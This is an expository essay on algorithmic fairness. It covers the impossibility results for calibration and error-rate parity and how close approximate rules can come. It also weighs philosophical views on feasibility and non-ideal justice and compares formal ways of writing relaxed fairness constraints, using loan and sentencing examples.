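Other pairs of criteria conflict too. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that when base rates differ, no informative but imperfect score can satisfy any two of statistical parity, separation and sufficiency.

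Some ways of setting up the problem avoid part of the conflict. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar's result that a calibrated score can sometimes lead to decisions with equal error rates, because only the score has to be calibrated. By Chouldechova's equation, those decisions must have unequal positive predictive values.

### How close a rule can come

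Suppose the court allows a gap of five points in each rate. The following figures satisfy the equation:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | 72.5% | 67.5% | 5 points |
| FNR | 32.5% | 27.5% | 5 points |
| FPR | 25.6% | 23.3% | 2.3 points |

These rates are mathematically possible, but the court still needs a tool that achieves them. In the group with the lower base rate, the tool must catch a larger share of the reoffenders (72.5% against 67.5%) and wrongly label a smaller share of the others. It must therefore distinguish reoffenders from others better in that group, which the court's data may not allow. If the tool distinguishes them equally well in both groups, a stricter cut-off in the group with the lower base rate can sometimes reduce all three gaps to about five points, but the cut-off then depends on the defendant's group.

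Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, work out how much unfairness must remain. They consider scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, and prove that

weighted sum of the gaps = mean squared error × [P(A | Y = 1) − P(A | Y = 0)].

The gaps on the left are differences between groups in the average score of reoffenders, in the average score of everyone else, and in what a given score means. The mean squared error is the average squared distance between the score and the outcome, which is 0 or 1. The term in brackets compares group A's share of the reoffenders with its share of everyone else. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget.

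If the court's two groups are equally large, the one with the higher base rate makes up 56% of reoffenders and 45% of everyone else. If a score is calibrated in both groups and has a mean squared error of 0.147, the remaining gaps between the groups' average scores must average about six points. For example, reoffenders might average 0.70 in one group and 0.64 in the other, and everyone else 0.30 and 0.24. To get the average gap down to five points, the court could improve the score until its error fell to about 0.12, or let the same score correspond to slightly different reoffending rates in the two groups. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can reduce one kind of unfairness only by increasing another, and one that reduces accuracy adds to the total. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel in the total, so it can be small even when the individual gaps are large.

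The equation is this simple only for yes-or-no outcomes. Elzayn and Goldin construct a case with a continuous outcome in which an imperfect score is both calibrated and balanced, even though the groups differ. Suppose borrowers repay anywhere from none to all of a debt, spread evenly over that range, and the score depends only on whether they will repay more than half. It predicts 75% repayment for those who will and 25% for the rest. If group membership is related only to which half borrowers fall into, the score is calibrated because borrowers with the same score repay the same share on average in both groups, and it is balanced because borrowers who repay the same share get the same score.

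Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, which can sound as if it rules out near-fairness as well. If all three of their conditions hold up to a relative error of ε, then either the base rates lie within f(ε) of each other or prediction is within f(ε) of perfect, where

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

At ε = 0.05, f(ε) is about 0.32. Base rates of 50% and 40% differ by much less than 32 points, so the theorem doesn't rule out anything in the court's case. It would do so only if the tolerance were tightened to about 0.9%. These results leave plenty of room for a rule that comes close to meeting every fairness criterion.

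### The fairness region

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, explore that room. They take all the combinations of error rates that keep the gaps between groups within a chosen margin, and call them the fairness region. For one version they found a formula. If groups may differ by up to ε in FPR, FNR and accuracy (the share of decisions that are correct), and their base rates differ by d, the region covers

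4ε/d − 4ε²/d²

of all the possible pairs of FPR and FNR. With a tolerance of five points and base rates 20 points apart, that comes to 75%. With base rates 10 points apart, it comes to 100%.

These figures are less encouraging than they look because the formula uses accuracy instead of PPV, and so leaves out sufficiency. If a rule's FPR and FNR are equal, and the same in every group, the rule is equally accurate in every group whatever the base rates. The formula therefore counts many rules that nobody would want. For example, a court that tossed a coin for each defendant would meet all three conditions exactly, because it would be wrong half the time about reoffenders and half the time about everyone else.

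Bell and colleagues found no such formula when they included PPV again, so they had a computer count the workable combinations in steps of one percentage point. It found 3,640 when the rates had to be equal and 199,314 with a margin of 10 points. At a margin of five points, workable combinations were common as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points. They were most common when both base rates were near 50%, and a higher PPV also made them more common.

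Bell and colleagues then examined five real datasets: Ukrainian school exams, Portuguese pupils' grades, Taiwanese loans, Bangladeshi diabetes questionnaires and an American census survey. They assumed that a decision maker had a fixed number of places, k, and that 30% of the people chosen would be mistakes. For each k, they looked for a set of people that kept the gaps between groups in false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value within a small margin. They found such a set for at least one k in all but three of the 32 combinations of a prediction task and a characteristic such as sex or race. One of the three exceptions was the German exam in the Ukrainian data, where the base rate was 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones. For commuting times, base rates differed by up to 21 percentage points between racial groups, but they were closer to 50%, and any k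 between 5% and 55% of the people worked.

Having fewer places tended to help. Bell and colleagues explain this through PPV, because a bank with few loans to give can choose the applicants it is surest about. A less welcome explanation is that a bank that can lend to only 5% of applicants refuses nearly all the creditworthy people in every group, so the gap between groups can't be very large. If it approves 8% of creditworthy people in one group and 4% in another, the gap is only four points, but those in the first group are twice as likely to get a loan.

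More seriously, the program selected these people using their actual outcomes. Bell and colleagues reason that if a suitable set of people exists, then so does a model that would select it, even if the model is just a list of those people. That is true, but a bank can't write the list without knowing who will repay. The experiment shows that a nearly fair selection is arithmetically possible, but not that anyone could learn a rule that makes one. Bell and colleagues leave open how to find such a model. Later papers are sometimes less careful. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), for example, cites Bell and colleagues for the claim that slightly looser constraints yield plenty of approximately fair models.

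### Degrees of compatibility

Evidence from models that people have actually trained is more mixed. Hertweck and Räz (2021), in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, measure how far a model misses each criterion using mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two things are unrelated. With A for the group, R for the prediction and Y for the outcome:

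- I(R; A) measures the failure of independence, meaning how much the prediction reveals about someone's group.
- I(R; A | Y) measures the failure of separation, meaning how much the prediction reveals about the group to someone who already knows the outcome.
- I(Y; A | R) measures the failure of sufficiency, meaning how much the group reveals about the outcome to someone who already knows the prediction.

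A model satisfies a criterion to degree d if the measure is at most d. Hertweck and Räz break the measures for separation and sufficiency into parts, two of which are the same. Subtracting one from the other leaves

I(Y; A | R) = I(R; A | Y) + I(Y; A) − I(R; A).

The term I(Y; A) depends only on how outcomes differ between the groups, so no model can change it. If a model achieves full statistical parity, I(R; A) is zero and sufficiency must fail by at least I(Y; A). Allowing some failure of parity leaves room for sufficiency to improve, so the conflict between the two criteria is a matter of degree.

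Hertweck and Räz trained logistic regression models on the COMPAS data, German credit records and the Adult census data. They penalised violations of one fairness criterion and measured the effect on the others. Penalising violations of independence also improved separation, and vice versa. Separation and sufficiency, the two criteria at issue in the COMPAS dispute, mostly did not improve together, except in the German credit data, where penalising violations of sufficiency seemed to help separation. Elzayn and Goldin found similar results on COMPAS. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and total unfairness grew as the models became less accurate.

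These tests cover few datasets, and Hertweck and Räz think a better mix of penalties might still improve separation and sufficiency together. But the rules they tested had to work before the outcomes were known, so their results are a better guide to what a bank can expect than those of a search done with hindsight.

It is also hard to know what a degree of fairness means. Hertweck and Räz rescale their measures to run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the greatest possible unfairness. On that scale, the bank's original rule, which approves 50% of group A and 25% of group B, misses independence by 0.05, and the rule with a 10-point tolerance misses it by 0.009. Someone in group B who heard the figure 0.05 would hardly guess that people in group A were twice as likely to get a loan. Hertweck and Räz say that what the values between 0 and 1 mean is an open question.

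### Who finds the gap acceptable

If a court did find a tool that came within five points on every criterion, Bell and colleagues would probably call it fair enough, because they start from the claim that practitioners are usually comfortable with approximate fairness. They offer no survey to support this, and even a good survey would show only what the people who build and use these tools will accept, when it is the people subject to the decisions who live with the results. Bell and colleagues do say that the margin should depend on advice from stakeholders and experts, and that a decision maker should settle it in advance.

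Elzayn and Goldin argue more convincingly that the worries behind the criteria come in degrees. If it is bad that people who won't reoffend get higher risk scores in one group than in another, it is worse when the difference is larger. This is a good reason to prefer a smaller gap when nothing else changes.

When criteria conflict, however, approximate fairness can mostly move mistakes from one group to the other. Per 1,000 defendants in each group, the court's tool that stays within five points on every measure wrongly labels 128 people in the group with the higher base rate, while the tool with equal PPV and FNR wrongly labels 150. In the other group, it wrongly labels 140 instead of 120. It also misses 12 or 13 more reoffenders in the group with the higher base rate and 10 fewer in the other. The total number of mistakes hardly changes, and whether the shift is an improvement depends on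 which comparison matters.

A compromise between criteria also assumes that each of them matters, which philosophers dispute. Stewart (2024), in *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness*, reports that Hedden thinks none of the standard statistical criteria is necessary for fairness, except perhaps calibration, while Grant defends a version of equalized odds. If Hedden is right, a court that accepts worse calibration to narrow the gap in error rates sacrifices the only one of these criteria that fairness might require. It would do better to aim for calibration, in full if possible.

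Adding criteria doesn't remove the need for this judgement. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite checklist can certify that a rule is fair, because as long as the two groups' data differ in any way, some further comparison will come out unequal. But they count a very wide range of differences in averages as failed criteria, and many of these are harmless, such as borrowers in one group having longer surnames on average. So the theorem is a good reason not to treat a passed checklist as proof of fairness, but it doesn't show that every rule treats somebody unfairly.

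### How much is really out of reach

No one has a duty to do the impossible, so a court that can't meet three fairness conditions at once does no wrong merely by missing one. But this excuses only the part of the shortfall that is unavoidable, and how much is unavoidable depends on what the court treats as fixed.

The philosopher Otto Sahlgren distinguishes hard constraints on feasibility, such as the laws of logic, which nobody can lift, from soft constraints, such as institutions, money and habits, which make something less likely without ruling it out. The impossibility theorem is a matter of logic, but it applies only where base rates differ, and unequal base rates are a soft constraint. Sahlgren suggests that base rates may be nearly equal when a model covers only a restricted local population. Elsewhere, political and technical changes could bring base rates together over a longer period.

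Erman, Furendal and Möller, in *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility*, reply that this is right but settles less than it seems to. Almost any demanding principle becomes achievable if it applies to a small enough part of life. A model that covers more people might make society fairer overall even if it meets fewer of the criteria. Because soft constraints come in degrees, feasibility alone can't determine what a decision maker should do about them. That decision requires moral argument about the particular case. Erman and colleagues also warn against basing the standard on present obstacles, since people once thought it infeasible to abolish slavery or give women the vote.

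Their reply seems right about the choice between a local and a general model. A local model also has fewer people to learn from, which makes chance differences larger. But Sahlgren's point about time matters for tolerances. If a court excuses a 10-point gap in false positive rates by pointing to unequal base rates, that excuse should weaken as the base rates converge or the tool improves. Elzayn and Goldin's unfairness budget shrinks in both cases. A court that sets its tolerance once and never revisits it is treating a soft constraint as a hard one.

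### Unequal shares of the mistakes

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, think that group fairness concerns decision rules that only approximate what justice requires. Theories of distributive justice mostly concern individuals, and might require that everyone have the same amount or that everyone have enough. If a rule gave every individual exactly what the right theory requires, comparing groups would reveal no further unfairness. But real rules make mistakes, which may fall more heavily on some groups, and on this view fairness criteria should detect that unequal burden. A decision maker therefore needs to check how close the rule comes to giving individuals what they should have, and then whether the shortfall is unfairly spread across groups.

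Suppose justice requires a loan for everyone who would repay it. The bank then falls short of the ideal each time it refuses such a person. With its single cut-off, it refuses 40% of them in group A and 67% in group B, and that difference is a further injustice. Refusing everybody would remove the difference but deny a loan to everyone who would repay, so levelling down would not make the bank just.

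Hertweck and colleagues give a good reason to accept an imperfect rule, which is that no bank can avoid every mistake. This reason doesn't extend as easily to an uneven spread of mistakes, because a bank often has some choice about whom its errors affect. Their view also makes compromise between fairness criteria less necessary than it first appears. Once the bank has decided what individuals should get, it knows which shortfalls to compare. If it settles on true positive rates, the impossibility results don't stop it from equalising them.

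### When getting closer makes things worse

Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, dispute a common assumption in arguments for approximate fairness, that a rule closer to the ideal is fairer than one further away. They compare work on fair algorithms to ideal theory in political philosophy, which describes a perfectly just society and measures the injustice of real societies by their distance from it. Researchers who choose a fairness metric and then minimise a rule's departure from it do the same on a small scale.

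One of their examples is the argument for race-blind policies. Even if a perfectly just society would take no notice of race, a society with a history of racial discrimination doesn't necessarily become more just by ending programmes that take race into account to repair the damage. The same gap between groups can have different causes, and a remedy that suits one cause may make another worse. The bank should correct group B's credit files if errors in them explain its low scores, but correcting the files won't help if the low scores come from decades of refused loans.

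Economists have a general theorem about this kind of mistake, called the theory of the second best. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that when one of the conditions for the best outcome cannot be met, it is in general no longer best to satisfy the others. A standard example is a monopoly that pollutes. Breaking it up removes one departure from the ideal market, but competition then lowers prices and raises output, which increases pollution.

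Moving closer to separation and sufficiency can also make treatment less equal when a tool predicts the wrong outcome. Hertweck and Räz describe two groups that use drugs at the same rate, although the police search one far more often. Suppose that 20% of each group use drugs, and that the police arrest 15% of one group and 5% of the other, all of them users. A tool that predicted these arrests perfectly would satisfy both criteria, but it would flag three-quarters of the drug users in one group and only a quarter in the other. A coin toss would fail sufficiency on the arrest figures, but it would flag the same share of drug users in both groups. The tool treats drug users less equally than the coin toss does because arrests don't accurately measure drug use.

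Scarcity can have the same effect. In an example from Hertweck and colleagues, ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive, but only forty units exist. Eight can live if two get nothing. If the medicine is divided equally, everyone gets four units and all ten die.

Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem removes the guarantee that narrowing a gap is an improvement. It doesn't show that narrowing a gap usually does harm, and in many cases it will still be an improvement. But a bank that has cut its gap from 25 points to 10 can't conclude from those numbers alone that it has become fairer. It also has to know how the scores arose, whether they measure the right thing and what happened to the people for whom the decision changed.

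The ideal itself may also be a poor one. Stewart examines what each criterion would require if it held for every way of dividing a population into groups. Calibration would require perfect prediction, while equalized odds would require only that everyone with the same outcome get the same score. A tool could meet that requirement by giving everyone the same score, or even by scoring every reoffender as safer than every non-reoffender. Stewart suggests using such ideals to test whether a criterion is plausible, which is useful even if no tool could reach them.

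### Comparing rules without an ideal

Even if distance from the ideal is unreliable, people may still be able to judge an imperfect rule. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argues in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that people can compare two arrangements without knowing what a perfect one would look like. Knowing that Everest is the highest mountain, for example, doesn't help anyone compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley. Sahlgren, in *When the Ideal Does Not Compute*, reports the same claim in a general form: a conception of perfect justice is neither necessary nor sufficient for judging what is unjust in actual circumstances.

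In another of Sen's examples, someone who prefers red wine to white may prefer either to a mixture of the two, even though the mixture is closer to red than white wine is. A compromise tool that misses every criterion by five points could be like this mixture. A court might have good reasons to choose the tool with equal PPV, and good reasons to choose one with equal error rates, but little reason to choose a tool that offers neither.

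Some comparisons are easy on Sen's approach. The bank's minimum approval rate gives loans to more people in both groups than its cheapest route to strict parity does. Unless the extra loans do more harm than good, the minimum rate is better for applicants, and we can see that without a complete theory of fair lending. The court's two tools are harder to compare, because one of them wrongly labels 22 fewer people in one group and 20 more in the other. The court still has to decide which group's wrong labels matter more, but on Sen's approach it can do so without first settling what a perfectly fair tool would be.

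Ideals can still have a role. Fazelpour and Lipton adopt the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's suggestion that people should treat ideals as hypotheses about how to solve an actual problem, and revise them if they don't work. Sahlgren likewise thinks that ideal and non-ideal approaches address different questions and can complement each other. The court's actual problem is that the tool labels some people high risk who would not have reoffended, and does so more often in one group. One proposal is to equalize false positive rates. Two others are to gather better evidence about each defendant and to make the consequences of the label milder. Milder consequences would help the people who are wrongly labeled even if the gap between groups stayed the same.

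## Ways to write a weaker fairness constraint

A court or bank that accepts less than full equality still has to write its requirement as a formula, and formulas that seem similar can permit very different decisions. One option is to require exact equality but compare fewer people, which means deciding whom to leave out.

### Whom to compare

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, start from the fact that any procedure based on predictions will treat some people worse than they deserve. Courts convict some innocent people, for example. If those people were born on odd dates slightly more often than on even ones, that would be bad luck, and the procedure could still be fair. If they are Black more often than white, the procedure seems unfair, because race affects how people are treated in many parts of life. The principle they draw from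 this, Fair Equality of Chances, has three ingredients:

- The benefit, U, is whatever good or harm the decisions distribute among decision subjects.
- The group is a socially important trait, such as race or sex, that does not justify unequal benefit.
- The justifier, J, is whatever does justify unequal benefit, such as need, effort or merit.

A decision rule satisfies the principle if

E(U | J = j, A) = E(U | J = j, B) for every value j.

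People with equally good claims should therefore expect the same benefit on average, whichever group they belong to.

Different choices of the benefit U and the justifier J produce different fairness criteria. Suppose a city gives money to children who would otherwise leave school early. The benefit is the money (D) and the justifier is whether the child would leave (Y), so the principle requires equalized odds. It requires sufficiency when the roles are reversed, so that the outcome is the benefit and the decision is the justifier. Loi and colleagues illustrate this with a company that lets amateurs drive racing cars and warns off those who are likely to crash. The benefit is surviving, and people who ignored a warning supposedly have a weaker claim to it. Loi and colleagues admit that this moral theory is unusual. Insurance may be a better example, because people who pay the same premium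 arguably deserve the same expected payout.

The principle doesn't determine what the justifier should be. Someone who thinks everybody has an equal claim to a loan gets statistical parity from it, and someone who thinks only repayment matters gets equalized odds. The principle is useful mainly because it makes people state the moral claim behind the criterion they choose.

Baumann and Heitz extend the principle by requiring equality only at the values of J that matter morally. In lending, where J is whether the applicant would repay, the bank can then compare only applicants who would repay, which turns equalized odds into equal opportunity.

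Equal opportunity also follows from a different premise, that would-be defaulters are no better or worse off with a loan than without one. The original principle then holds for them whatever the bank does, so there is no need to declare their treatment irrelevant. The extension, which leaves them out, is needed only when the decision does affect them, and leaving them out is hardest to defend in that case.

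Lending is such a case if, as Baumann and Heitz acknowledge, a default harms the borrower. How unequally that harm falls depends on how the bank equalises its true positive rates. Hertweck and colleagues suggest illustrative values for borrowers: +10 for a loan they repay, −5 for a loan they default on, −1 for a refusal when they would have repaid, and 0 for a refusal when they would have defaulted. If the bank equalises true positive rates at 60% by lending to 60 of the people in group B who scored 0.6, about 24 of them will default. As a result, 45% of would-be defaulters in group B get a loan, compared with 20% in group A. They lose 2.2 units each on average, compared with 1.0 in group A, even though the bank has met equal opportunity exactly.

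### Allowing for legitimate factors

Conditional statistical parity narrows the comparison in another way. It requires equal rates of positive decisions among people who share some legitimate factor L:

P(D = 1 | L = l, A) = P(D = 1 | L = l, B) for each value l.

An employer might compare men and women with the same education and experience. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) counts a factor L as legitimate if ethics, the law or both can justify using it. L corresponds to the justifier in Fair Equality of Chances.

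A rule can satisfy conditional parity without satisfying statistical parity, and vice versa, although *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* (Hertweck and Heitz, 2021) describes the first as a relaxation of the second. Suppose the bank treats its own score as the legitimate factor. Its original cut-off approves everyone at 0.9 and refuses everyone at 0.6, so it satisfies conditional parity exactly, despite a 25-point gap in approval rates. The rule that achieves strict statistical parity at the lowest cost violates conditional parity, because it approves everyone in group B with a score of 0.9 but only half of those in group A.

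If the score is the legitimate factor, any rule that uses only the score satisfies conditional parity. *Machine learning fairness notions* warns that decision makers can game this constraint, and recommends asking domain experts or legal officers which factors to allow. Their advice helps only if they consider where each factor came from.

Hertweck and Heitz give the example of bank clerks who are more lenient with men about repayment deadlines. Men then have better credit histories than women who paid just as reliably. Among people with the same history, women will repay more often, so there is a case for approving them more often. If 90% of women and 85% of men with a certain history would repay, a bank with a cut-off of 86% would want to lend to the women and refuse the men, but conditional parity requires it to treat them alike.

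A bank can detect this kind of bias by checking whether people with the same history repay at the same rate in both groups. But a factor can pass that test and still be a product of injustice. If group B has less wealth because earlier lenders avoided its neighbourhoods, wealth may still predict repayment equally well in both groups. Treating wealth as legitimate would then leave the effects of that exclusion out of the comparison.

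### Five forms of tolerance

A weaker constraint can allow some inequality between the groups instead of comparing fewer people. There are at least five ways to write such a constraint. In the table, "higher" and "lower" are the higher and lower of the two groups' rates, such as approval rates.

| Form | Formula | Where it is useful | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum difference | higher − lower ≤ ε | When the number of people affected matters | Permits very unequal chances when both rates are low |
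| Minimum ratio | lower ÷ higher ≥ γ | When relative chances matter | Gives different answers for approvals and refusals |
| Penalty | maximise E(U) − λ × (higher − lower) | When someone can put a price on the gap | Guarantees no particular gap |
| Cap on the worst group's loss | loss in every group ≤ c | When levelling down is a danger | Permits any gap below the cap |
| Required reduction | disparity ≤ α × original disparity | When improving an existing system | Lets the most unequal systems keep the most inequality |

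The first two look almost interchangeable, but they can disagree completely:

| Approval rates | Difference | Ratio of approvals | Ratio of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 1% | 1 point | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 90% and 80% | 10 points | 0.89 | 0.5 |

The first pair of approval rates meets a tolerance of five points but not a minimum ratio of 0.8, while the second meets the ratio but not the tolerance. The difference between the rates shows how many more people would get a loan if the worse-off group's rate were raised to match the other group's. For every 1,000 applicants from the worse-off group, that is 10 more people in the first case and 100 more in the second. The ratio compares the chances of an applicant from that group with those of someone in the other group, and in the first case they are half as good.

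As the last column shows, only the ratio constraint depends on whether one compares approvals or rejections. Hertweck and Heitz note that this choice makes no difference under exact statistical parity, because if one pair of rates is equal, so is the other. It also makes no difference when the constraint is a maximum difference, since a 10-point gap in approvals is also a 10-point gap in rejections. But at approval rates of 90% and 80%, people in the worse-off group are rejected twice as often, which the ratio of approval rates doesn't show.

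When a constraint sets a minimum ratio between two groups' rates, whether a rule passes can depend on whether those rates count wrong decisions or correct ones. Baumann and Heitz used ProPublica's COMPAS records to build a rule for detaining defendants, chosen only for accuracy. Among defendants who would not have reoffended, it detained 35% of Black defendants and 21% of white defendants, a ratio of 0.6. It correctly released the other 65% and 79%, a ratio of 0.82. With a minimum ratio of 0.8, the same decisions fail on wrongful detentions and pass on correct releases.

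When groups are equally large, the ratio is stricter on the less common result, so anyone who wants to pass has an incentive to compare the more common result. It is better to compare the result people would complain about, which here is being locked up without good reason. A lender that can't decide whether numbers or relative chances matter more could require both a maximum difference and a minimum ratio.

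### Penalties, caps and required reductions

A penalty lets the decision maker keep any gap but subtracts λ units of utility for each point. The decision maker never has to give up more than λ units to close a point, which protects it from ruinous losses. But the resulting gap can be hard to predict. The bank loses 0.6 units for each point it closes, because it has to turn away two people in group A with a score of 0.9. If the penalty is 0.5 units per point, the bank accepts the penalty and keeps the full 25-point gap. If the penalty is 0.7, the bank closes the gap completely. No penalty of this form makes the bank prefer a 10-point gap to every other gap.

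A penalty of 0.03 units per squared point of the gap would lead to a result in between. With a finer score, an ordinary penalty could do so too, because the bank would first refuse people just above the cut-off, and each further point would cost more. Both penalties require someone to choose λ, which Hertweck and colleagues point out is difficult without a clear idea of how large the trade-off will be. A bank that wants a 10-point gap would do better to specify it directly, unless it needs the penalty for training.

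A cap compares each group with a fixed number instead of with another group. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) minimises a model's overall error while keeping every group's error below a chosen limit. The lowest limit that any available model can meet is the minimax value, the smallest possible error for the group with the largest error. The paper shows that no group has a higher error in a minimax solution than in a model with equal errors across groups. One way to build the best equal-error model is to start with the minimax model and deliberately add mistakes in the groups with lower error.

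In the bank example, the bank would make the fewest mistakes in both groups by lending to everybody, because even people with a score of 0.6 are more likely to repay than not. It would then be wrong about 25% of group A and 32.5% of group B. To equalise these error rates, it would have to make 15 more mistakes in group A, which would help nobody in group B. But lending to everybody would cost the bank 405 units. The error rate is a poor measure of loss here because it gives a default the same weight as refusing a good customer.

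A cap on a more relevant loss gives a more sensible result. Suppose the bank may refuse no more than 60% of the creditworthy applicants in either group. It currently refuses 40% in group A and 67% in group B, so it has to make 15 more loans in group B, which reduces its profit from 45 to 18 but takes nothing from group A. Diana and colleagues note that minimising one kind of error in the worst-off group would be trivial, because a bank that approves everyone never refuses a creditworthy person. The cap avoids this by letting the decision maker pursue its own goal once every group is within the limit. It also works for overlapping groups, such as women, Black applicants and Black women.

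The drawback is that this constraint does not limit inequality below the cap. Under the bank's new rule, the refusal rate for creditworthy people is still 20 percentage points higher in group B than in group A.

Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, consider ε hard to interpret and propose a relative target instead. They require the unfairness of a model to be at most a fraction α of what it would be without any constraint. Their method is for numerical predictions, such as salaries, and full fairness means that the predictions have the same distribution in every group. If f\* is the most accurate prediction and f₀ is the best fully fair one, the best compromise is

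√α × f\* + (1 − √α) × f₀,

and its cost in accuracy is (1 − √α)² times the cost of full fairness.

Setting α to 1/2 halves the measured unfairness, with only about 8.6% of the accuracy loss that full fairness would cause. But the measure uses squared distances, so the gap between groups shrinks by less than half. If the average predicted salaries of two groups are 50,000 and 40,000, setting α to 1/2 leaves a gap of about 7,100, not 5,000. Halving the gap requires an α of 1/4, which raises the accuracy loss to 25% of the loss under full fairness. That is still a good trade-off, but someone who read α as the share of the gap that remains would expect 1/2 to reduce the gap much more than it does.

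The model's designer also has to choose which group's salaries to adjust. Depending on the weights in the unfairness formula, the model can bring a minority's salaries close to the majority's, bring the majority's close to the minority's, or adjust both. If the majority earns more, the first choice mostly raises pay and the second mostly cuts it, even with the same α.

A relative target is reasonable for measuring progress, but it allows larger gaps to lenders that start with larger gaps. If two lenders have gaps of 40 and 10 points and both must halve them, the first is allowed to keep a gap of 20 points, twice what the second started with. A lender that expects such a requirement also has a reason to present an unusually unequal model as its baseline.

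### Similar people, with a few exceptions

All of these forms compare groups, and a rule can meet them while treating particular people arbitrarily. Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and others introduced in 2012, instead requires similar people to get similar treatment. It needs a similarity metric d, a number for how different two people are in the respects that matter for the decision. If h(x) is the probability that person x gets a positive decision, then for every pair of people

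|h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′).

This is very demanding. A rule may satisfy it for everyone in the training data and break it for new applicants. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, also describe a task for which a simple rule exists that is perfectly fair and perfectly accurate, but no efficient program that insists on perfect fairness can find anything much better than guessing, given standard assumptions from cryptography. They therefore allow a small slack s in each comparison and a small share q of exceptions:

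P( |h(x) − h(x′)| > d(x, x′) + s ) ≤ q,

where x and x′ are two people drawn at random. Efficient programs can learn rules that meet this weaker condition, and a rule that meets it on a large enough sample will very probably come close to meeting it in the population.

The guarantee no longer covers every person. Suppose q, the share of pairs allowed to be exceptions, is 1% and 10,000 people apply. There are about 50 million pairs, so half a million may be exceptions. That is enough for the rule to treat 50 people differently from everybody else, however similar they are. The rule still passes even if those 50 are the only applicants from a small ethnic minority. Rothblum and Yona promise protection on average for every group whose share of the population is well above q, without anyone having to list the groups in advance, but not for single people or small groups.

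Allowing a gap between groups therefore puts different people at risk than allowing a share of exceptions. A five-point gap usually affects a large group that someone has identified and can monitor, while exceptions may affect a few people nobody has thought to check.

The larger difficulty is the metric. If the bank considers two applicants similar when their scores are close, even its original cut-off is unfair, because someone just above 0.86 is certain to get a loan and someone just below is certain not to. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, says that the need for a metric suited to each task has kept individual fairness out of practical use. She proposes building one from the judgements of a person who knows the field and has no explicit biases. Rothblum and Yona suggest that credit scores could serve as metrics, but a score shaped by past discrimination would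 make people who ought to count as similar look different, as biased credit histories do under conditional parity. For cases where the metric is unknown, *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) describes a weaker version by Kim and others that requires only that similar subgroups get similar treatment on average.

### Replacing equality with another goal

Some proposals give up equality as the goal. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, keep the benefit, the groups and the justifier, and add a further choice, the pattern that a just distribution should follow. Write U(worse) and U(better) for the average benefit in the worse-off and better-off groups, among people with equal claims. Four patterns are:

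- Egalitarian: make U(better) − U(worse) as small as possible.
- Maximin: make U(worse) as large as possible.
- Prioritarian: make k × U(worse) + U(better) as large as possible, with k greater than 1.
- Minimum threshold, which philosophers call sufficientarian: make sure that both values are at least t.

(The last has nothing to do with the statistical criterion called sufficiency.) The bank can score its earlier rules this way, using the illustrative values for borrowers and counting only people who would repay:

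| Rule | Group A | Group B | Egalitarian gap | Maximin score | Prioritarian score (k = 2) | At least 3 in both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 5.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 10.9 | No |
| Gap of at most 10 points | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 9.0 | No |
| Strict parity at least cost | 2.3 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 7.3 | No |
| At least 30% approved in each group | 5.6 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 11.9 | Yes |
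| Strict parity by lending more to group B | 5.6 | 5.1 | 0.5 | 5.1 | 15.8 | Yes |

Least-cost strict parity ranks first of the five rules on the egalitarian measure and last on maximin and the prioritarian score. The 10-point tolerance has the same maximin score as no constraint because it doesn't benefit group B.

These scores can also account for how a decision affects people. Baumann and colleagues imagine a new cancer drug that causes serious side effects in some patients. A patient loses nothing if the drug works without side effects, 0.4 of a healthy year without treatment, and 0.8 with treatment and side effects. Treatment therefore helps on average only if the chance of avoiding side effects is above 50%. The hospital already treats everyone above that level, but a smaller share of minority patients reaches it. To equalise treatment rates, the hospital would have to treat minority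 patients below 50% or withhold the drug from majority patients above it. Treating a patient with a 40% chance, for example, would raise their expected loss from 0.4 to 0.48. Doing some of each would leave both groups worse off. Maximin forbids this if the hospital has estimated the harms correctly.

The bank's scores also depend on such estimates. If the bank counted all applicants, and a default harmed a borrower by 17 units instead of 5, lending more to group B would lower that group's score.

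Barsotti and Koçer (2022), in *MinMax fairness*, defend a version of maximin with an argument from the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own talents, race or wealth. He thought they would protect themselves against ending up at the bottom, and would accept inequalities only if these helped the worst-off. Barsotti and Koçer conclude that a model should minimise the largest error it makes for any group. The argument is somewhat weaker for a single model than for a whole society, which was Rawls's concern, because people who would insure themselves against a life of poverty might be less cautious about one lender's error rate. Barsotti and Koçer also define a fair model as one that doesn't make more systematic errors for any subgroup than for others. That definition seems to require equality, but a minimax model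 can leave one group with many more errors than another, as long as no other model would reduce the larger number.

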